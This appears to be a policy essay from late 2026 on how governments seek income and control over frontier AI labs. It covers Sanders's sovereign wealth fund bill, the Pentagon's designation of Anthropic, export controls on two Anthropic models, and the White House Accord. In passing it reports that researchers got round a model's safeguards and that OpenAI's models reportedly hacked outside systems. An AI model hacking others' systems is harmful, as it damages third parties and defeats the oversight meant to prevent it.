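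In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was in early talks about giving the US government 5 per cent of its shares, worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. OpenAI had first approached the White House about a government stake more than a year earlier, according to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) reports that the other leading developers would also give 5 per cent, and that the fund for these shares might resemble Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The plan would probably need an act of Congress, and it wasn't clear whether OpenAI's rivals supported it.

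The offer looks a little like what the American companies did in Saudi Arabia, where sharing profits may have helped delay nationalization for decades. Senator Bernie Sanders was more critical, suggesting that people like Altman and Trump were thinking "maybe we'll buy off the public" (Newsday, 2026).

Sanders introduced his own plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. It would give the government half of the shares in every company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. The companies would have to issue new shares to the government, so a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, which would halve the existing owners' stake.

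The bill covers data centres, AI chips and advanced robotics as well as large AI models. Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to separate it from their AI business. This would be very hard for a company like Google, which uses AI throughout its search engine. Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimated the value of the shares at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026). Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would together have been worth only about $0.9 trillion at the time, so most of the fund's value would come from shares in other companies.

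Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's value each year, or about $350 billion, just over $1,000 per person. Sanders said the money would come from dividends, because the fund wouldn't sell its shares. Private shareholders would own the other half of the companies and receive equal dividends, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total. Sanders admitted that many of the companies aren't profitable yet.

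He calls the levy a one-time tax, but the bill also applies it to any shares a company issues later. If a lab sold new shares to investors for $10 billion, it would have to give the fund the same number for free. That would cost existing shareholders $10 billion. The fund would already own half of the existing shares, so private owners would bear $5 billion of that. This would be very expensive for labs that depend on investors to pay for their next model, and for labs that pay their researchers partly in shares.

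A seven-person commission would manage the fund. The president would choose its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would vote the government's shares and put its own representatives on company boards. These representatives would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and solvency. They could do so even against the company's financial interests, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it.

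The bill would also give the government half of every class of shares. This matters for a company like Anthropic, whose planned structure gives a few special shares most of the power. The bill would apparently make Anthropic issue a second copy of each special share, giving the government as much power as the trust and the founders.

By late October, none of the proposals for public stakes in AI companies had succeeded, and in December the leading developers are still in private hands. Sanders's bill has only one sponsor. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

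### Is AI a public resource like oil?

Sanders presents Norway's and Alaska's oil funds as models. DeHaven (2026) replies in the Cato Institute article *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders’s Sovereign Wealth Fund* that those governments already owned or controlled the oil and were investing income from public property, whereas Sanders would take private companies' shares.

The bill answers this by declaring AI a public resource, on the grounds that developers trained their models on books, art, code and conversations that millions of people produced. This argument has some merit, since most of those people received nothing. But it better supports paying the people whose work the developers used than taking half of a company that makes chips or robots. Books also differ from oil in that using them does not deplete them.

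DeHaven's objection doesn't rule out taking a large share of the rent by other means. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent, and private companies still drill there, partly because they can deduct their investment costs and partly because they trust the government not to change the rules suddenly. A government could tax AI rents in a similar way without owning shares. It could also buy shares at the market price. According to Fortune (2026), countries including Canada, Britain, South Korea and Saudi Arabia have begun to plan AI-focused wealth funds.

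The US Constitution is another obstacle. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) cites the legal scholar Ilya Somin, who argues that taking half of a company's stock is confiscation even if Congress calls it a tax. If the courts agreed, the government would have to pay for the shares and would lose most of the financial gain. Huddleston and DeHaven also doubt that a gift of shares would be voluntary when the same government awards contracts and enforces competition law. Shell's experience in Russia suggests that they are right to worry.

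### Regulating a company you own

DeHaven compares a government that owns shares in AI companies to a referee with money on the teams. A regulator might hesitate to enforce a safety rule that would reduce the value of the government's shares, and an official buying AI services might favour companies in which the government holds shares. People who want more public control of AI have a similar concern. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that the proposed fund's managers would promote chip sales as eagerly as private investors do. It points out that Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies but doesn't seem to have made them any greener.

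How much a government shareholding would tempt regulators to favour a company depends on its size. The government already has a financial interest in every profitable company, because it taxes profits at 21 per cent. If a company earns 100, pays the full rate and distributes the remaining 79, a 5 per cent shareholding adds about 4 to the government's 21. That is very unlikely to corrupt a regulator who wasn't already tempted by the 21. A 50 per cent shareholding would be a much bigger temptation, because it would add 39.5.

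Sanders's commissioners would have some protection because the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But even well-run funds face political pressure. The Hoover Institution notes that Norwegians still argue about which companies their fund should exclude and how it should use its votes.

The American Action Forum, another think tank, objects that the government would have representatives with identical goals on the boards of all the competing labs. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating the labs' competitive behaviour, but if the representatives all voted the same way, it would be hard to prove that they had coordinated. This may be the most damaging objection, because state-owned firms seem to do best when they have real competitors.

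### A share of the income or control of the decisions

A government can receive much of a company's income without having any control over it. It can also have a lot of control without receiving any income, as with the "golden share" U.S. Steel gave the government, which lets it veto plant closures and certain other decisions. The table shows what the government would receive if a company earned 100 before tax, paid the full 21 per cent tax and distributed the rest.

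| Arrangement | Government's income | Government's control |
|---|---|---|
| Profits tax only | 21 | None from ownership |
| Tax and a golden share | 21 | Veto over certain decisions |
| Tax and 5% of the shares | 25 | Hardly any |
| Tax and 50% of the shares, as in Sanders's bill | 60.5 | Enough votes to block decisions, and seats on the board |
| Full ownership | 100 | Complete |

A profits tax of 60.5 per cent would bring in as much as Sanders's plan and leave the companies' owners in charge, so a government that only wants the rents has little reason to take votes or board seats. Dario Amodei has made a milder suggestion, that taxes on relevant companies could fund a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour.

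Sanders wants both the money and the control. He wants the control so that the public can stop companies from using AI in ways that put large numbers of people out of work, not to win a war or make the economy grow faster. An economic motive can therefore lead a government to demand control too, if it worries more about lost jobs than lost revenue. But Sanders's two aims could conflict. If the companies made most of their profits by replacing workers, the commission could protect those workers only by cutting the dividends that pay for everyone's $1,000.

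## What governments have done, and which motive each step fits

If American officials believed that AGI would decide wars, they would probably try to keep the strongest models secret and control their use. If they cared mostly about growth, they would probably help companies sell those models widely. Officials may also act because they fear that AI will cause accidents or help criminals. This safety motive is neither military nor economic, and it has become important.

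### What American law allows

The Defense Production Act lets the president control who gets scarce supplies and make companies fill government orders before any others. In 2023, President Biden used another part of the Act to order developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The original Act of 1950 also let the government requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. So a president could probably use the Act to direct a lab's computing power to military work, but not to take its shares.

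It is less clear whether the Act could make a lab change its model. A steel mill filling an urgent army order makes its usual product, but a lab that retrains a model to drop its limits on weapons is making a new one. The lab could argue in court that the Act doesn't cover such retraining.

The United States has seized vital industries before. In December 1917 freight cars were jamming the eastern ports, and the private railways couldn't clear them. President Wilson took control of the railways under a 1916 law written for wartime transport. Congress guaranteed the owners their average operating income from the previous three years, and the government ran the railways as one system until March 1920. It lost more than a billion dollars, and Congress rejected the unions' campaign to keep the railways public. A guarantee based on the previous three years' income would be worth nothing to an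 AI company that had lost money throughout that time.

The military case for Wilson's takeover of the telephones in 1918 was weaker, because the network hadn't broken down. But Albert Burleson, the postmaster general who took charge of it, had wanted a publicly owned telephone network for years, and the war gave him a chance to try that economic policy.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Although nobody doubted that the army needed steel, the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three, because neither the Constitution nor any Act of Congress gave him the power. He could have tried the requisition power in the Defense Production Act, but his lawyers called it too cumbersome for the emergency. After the ruling, the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

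A president who wanted to seize an AI lab would therefore need a law that allowed it, and AI's military importance wouldn't be enough. However, the Supreme Court took eight weeks to stop Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Truman could return the mills undamaged, but a government that held an AI lab for that long could copy its model weights, and officials would still know what they had learned after a court ordered them to return the lab.

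### The "soft nationalization" argument

In August 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, predicted that the US government would want more control over AI companies as AI became more important to national security, but would take ownership only as a last resort. They argued that full nationalization would be legally difficult and might slow down the companies that kept America ahead. The government already had, or could easily get, many lesser powers, such as licences, export limits, security rules and board seats. They expected it to combine just enough of these to meet its needs, an approach they called soft nationalization.

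The argument is persuasive but too easy to confirm, because almost any new rule could count as part of the process. It is more useful as a prediction that frightened officials will use whichever power is most readily available.

Three months later, the commission on relations with China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program", but its proposal was also milder than the name suggests. It wanted Congress to fund long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department to give AI equipment the highest priority rating available under the Defense Production Act. Congress hasn't created the programme. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. It combines the Energy Department's computers and scientific data into a platform for AI research, with private companies as partners. Its purposes include national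 security, but it looks more like a science programme than a race to AGI, and it doesn't give the government control of the AI labs.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The terms prohibited using Anthropic's Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the requirement. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth declared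 Claude a "significant supply chain risk". The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Amodei said at the time that the department had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its limits. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

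Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. She struck down Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic, an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it, and one of the designations. But the Pentagon could still stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

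An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

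On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In November, Morse thought the court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

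The department's motive was plainly military, and one of its arguments supports Aschenbrenner. Unlike a jet engine, which doesn't change after the air force buys it, Claude can behave differently each time Anthropic trains a new version. The court agreed that the military couldn't just keep using an old version. A government that relies on a private model therefore also depends on the developer's future decisions.

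Yet Hegseth responded by dropping Anthropic as a supplier, which is nearly the opposite of seizing it. He could do this because other companies also sold advanced models. Dropping Anthropic would have made no sense if it had been the only source of a decisive weapon.

The case also suggests that purchasing can be a stronger form of control than it looks. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), many times the value of the contract.

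### Limits on releasing models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to let the government test their most capable models before release. The arrangement is voluntary, and the government can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer's trusted partners get it (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government went beyond voluntary measures when the Commerce Department applied export controls to two versions of an Anthropic model. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using either version, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had released both versions on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for cyber defence. The controls came after researchers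 at Amazon found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the government's action the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The two sides gave different accounts of the cause. According to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that the method revealed only routine defensive abilities, and that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but if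 it was right, the controls withheld nothing new from China.

The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to reimpose the controls. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, though Sam Altman complained that the process wasn't "optimal".

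In July two people told CNBC that the administration had begun to decide which companies could use new models, partly through a cyber-security clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. A White House official denied this, saying release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts appear in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). After what happened in June, a company might reasonably treat a government request as an order.

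The motives here are hard to separate because the same safeguard keeps a hacking tool from Chinese intelligence, which is a military aim, and from criminals who attack hospitals, which is a safety aim. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe leaned towards the military motive when he compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

Economic interests weighed against the shutdown. European politicians called it a "kill switch" and said that Europe needed its own AI. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that America would lose the race if it got bogged down in its own rules. The government restored access to the models within three weeks, which suggests that it worried about losing customers and didn't want only a weapon.

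### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards, and refers only vaguely to possible future laws. Trump described it as "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

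A task force to carry out the accord adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December it agreed the first deadlines with the companies. Each company has until 31 December to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and to hire an outside auditor to do the same. Standards for controls and reviews by boards will follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Companies face no penalties for missing the dates (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

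The stated purpose is safety, and the accord followed a series of serious AI security failures. But Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which suggests officials also see a national security problem. The light touch has an economic explanation, since Trump promised on the day of the signing not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution.

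### China and Britain

China's government has broader powers. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets it requisition civilian property in an emergency, and a 2017 law requires companies and citizens to help the intelligence services. Since 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer many kinds of generative AI to the public. State investors have also bought tiny stakes in some internet companies. In 2021 one bought 1 per cent of an important subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and got a seat on the subsidiary's board.

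Military and economic motives don't fully explain these steps. China's 2023 rules require AI to uphold "core socialist values", so part of the motive is control over what people read. The ByteDance stake probably had a similar purpose, since 1 per cent of the profits is too little to explain it.

Other Chinese measures are meant to keep technology in China. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would examine Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that Chinese founders had moved to Singapore. The review fits the economic channel best, though the ministry could give security reasons too. Chinese developers still have private shareholders and compete with each other, even though the government could easily overrule them. This is some evidence that the government doesn't yet regard AGI as a weapon it must build itself, but the evidence is weak because a government with that much power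 over companies gains little by owning them.

Britain has mostly relied on testing. It set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, when the institute began to give more weight to crime and national security. Developers voluntarily let the institute test their models, and Britain still has no law specifically for frontier AI. Ministers can block a foreign takeover of an AI company on security grounds under a 2021 Act. The government has also promised up to £500 million to support British AI companies for economic reasons.

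Britain couldn't easily follow Aschenbrenner's plan. Its best-known lab, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. Parliament could nationalize the London offices, but most of the chips would be abroad and the researchers could leave.

### Sorting the motives

The table gives a rough classification of the main steps. The motives are inferences from what officials said and did.

| Step | Form of control | Main motive | Other motives |
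|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Public research platform with private partners | Economic | Military |
| Exclusion of Claude, March 2026 | Purchasing, used as a penalty | Military | Retaliation, according to one judge |
| Early access to models, June 2026 | Voluntary testing | Safety | Military |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Export limits | Military | Safety |
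| White House Accord, September 2026 | Self-regulation | Safety | Economic, in its light touch |
| China's rules for generative AI, 2023 | Licensing | Political control | Safety |
| China's review of the Manus sale, January 2026 | Limits on foreign takeovers | Economic | Military |
| Britain's model testing, since 2023 | Voluntary testing | Safety | Military |

The two harshest American steps had mainly military motives, which fits the view that military fears lead governments to take more control than economic hopes do. But both steps targeted Anthropic, which had already quarrelled with the administration, so part of the harshness may have been personal or political. Limits on American chip exports also have a mainly military motive, although they protect an economic lead too. Proposals for public stakes in AI companies have mainly economic motives, and so far none has been carried out.

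### Advocates of a takeover

Calls to nationalize AI companies returned in 2026 after Anthropic held back its Mythos model, as the R Street Institute noted. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) makes one of the most radical in his November essay, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*. He wants the government to take the companies without paying their owners, using the Defense Production Act as "the lever of victory".

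Aschenbrenner and Ackerman both call AI a weapon of mass destruction. But Aschenbrenner wants the state to control it so that America can beat China, while Ackerman is alarmed that the companies are already embedding themselves in the security state. Ackerman also wants to protect jobs and to stop a few very rich people from deciding everyone's future. Ackerman's political case is coherent, but the legal case is poor because the Act no longer includes a power to requisition property and the Constitution requires compensation. The proposal would need a new law and probably a very different Supreme Court.

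Other writers have designed a central project for safety. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international consortium that would be the only body allowed to build the most advanced AI. Member states would ban such work everywhere else. Their plan would remove the race that Aschenbrenner wants America to win, but the United States and China would both have to join, and each would have to believe that the other wasn't cheating.

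A purely national project is easier to set up but more dangerous in another way. In 2024, researchers at Forethought, including Tom Davidson, considered whether the Western labs should merge into one. They thought a merger might improve security but might also provoke China to race harder. They tentatively opposed it, mainly because whoever controlled the only project would have enormous power. A president who controlled the only lab would raise the same worry Aschenbrenner has about a chief executive.

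### How the forecast has done so far

Aschenbrenner was right that national-security officials would become much more involved. In mid-2024 it would have seemed far-fetched that within two years Washington would force a company to switch off its best model, or that the head of the CIA would compare such models to nuclear weapons. He also expected the labs to join the government's effort "voluntarily". Anthropic's promises in June were voluntary in roughly that sense, since the company made them under pressure, while its model was offline.

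The central prediction hasn't come true, because the government neither owns the labs nor directs what they build. Cheng and Katzke's forecast has been more accurate, since officials have combined purchasing, export limits, testing and informal pressure without taking any shares in the labs.

Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration, perhaps of AI hacking, to help prompt the state to step in. The government's reaction to a report of such hacking is the evidence that fits his prediction least. In September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's models had hacked outside systems, months after executives dismissed internal warnings. The same day, the White House asked AI companies to police themselves.

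A simple calculation shows how much this should matter. Suppose someone gave the takeover a 60 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2028, and thought that if it did happen, there was only a 15 per cent chance of it coming before the end of 2026. Having seen no takeover by then, they should lower their estimate very little:

(0.6 × 0.85) / (0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4) = 0.56

Suppose they also think such a mild response to the hacking was half as likely if a takeover is coming as if one isn't. Their estimate then falls to about 39 per cent. The numbers are made up, but the official response changes the estimate much more than the lack of a takeover does. Someone who thinks the hacking was too minor to count as the demonstration would stay close to 56 per cent.

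These steps don't show whether AGI would decide wars, because officials in 2026 were reacting to models that could find software flaws, not to anything that could disarm a nuclear power. They may have left the labs alone because they think AGI's value is mostly economic, don't expect it soon, or haven't thought about it much. They might act very differently after an attack that shut down a city's electricity.

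Public records also leave out secret work. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people before most of Congress knew what it was for. An AI project on that scale would be harder to hide, because data centres show up in satellite pictures and the labs' staff talk to journalists. A small classified programme that used copies of existing models would be much easier to hide.

Aschenbrenner's view would gain strong support if, over the next two years, Congress passed a law letting the president take control of a lab, the government paid a lab to stop selling its best model, or researchers needed security clearances to work on the next one. A binding version of the accord would be weaker evidence, because governments regulate many industries that they never intend to run. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering one.
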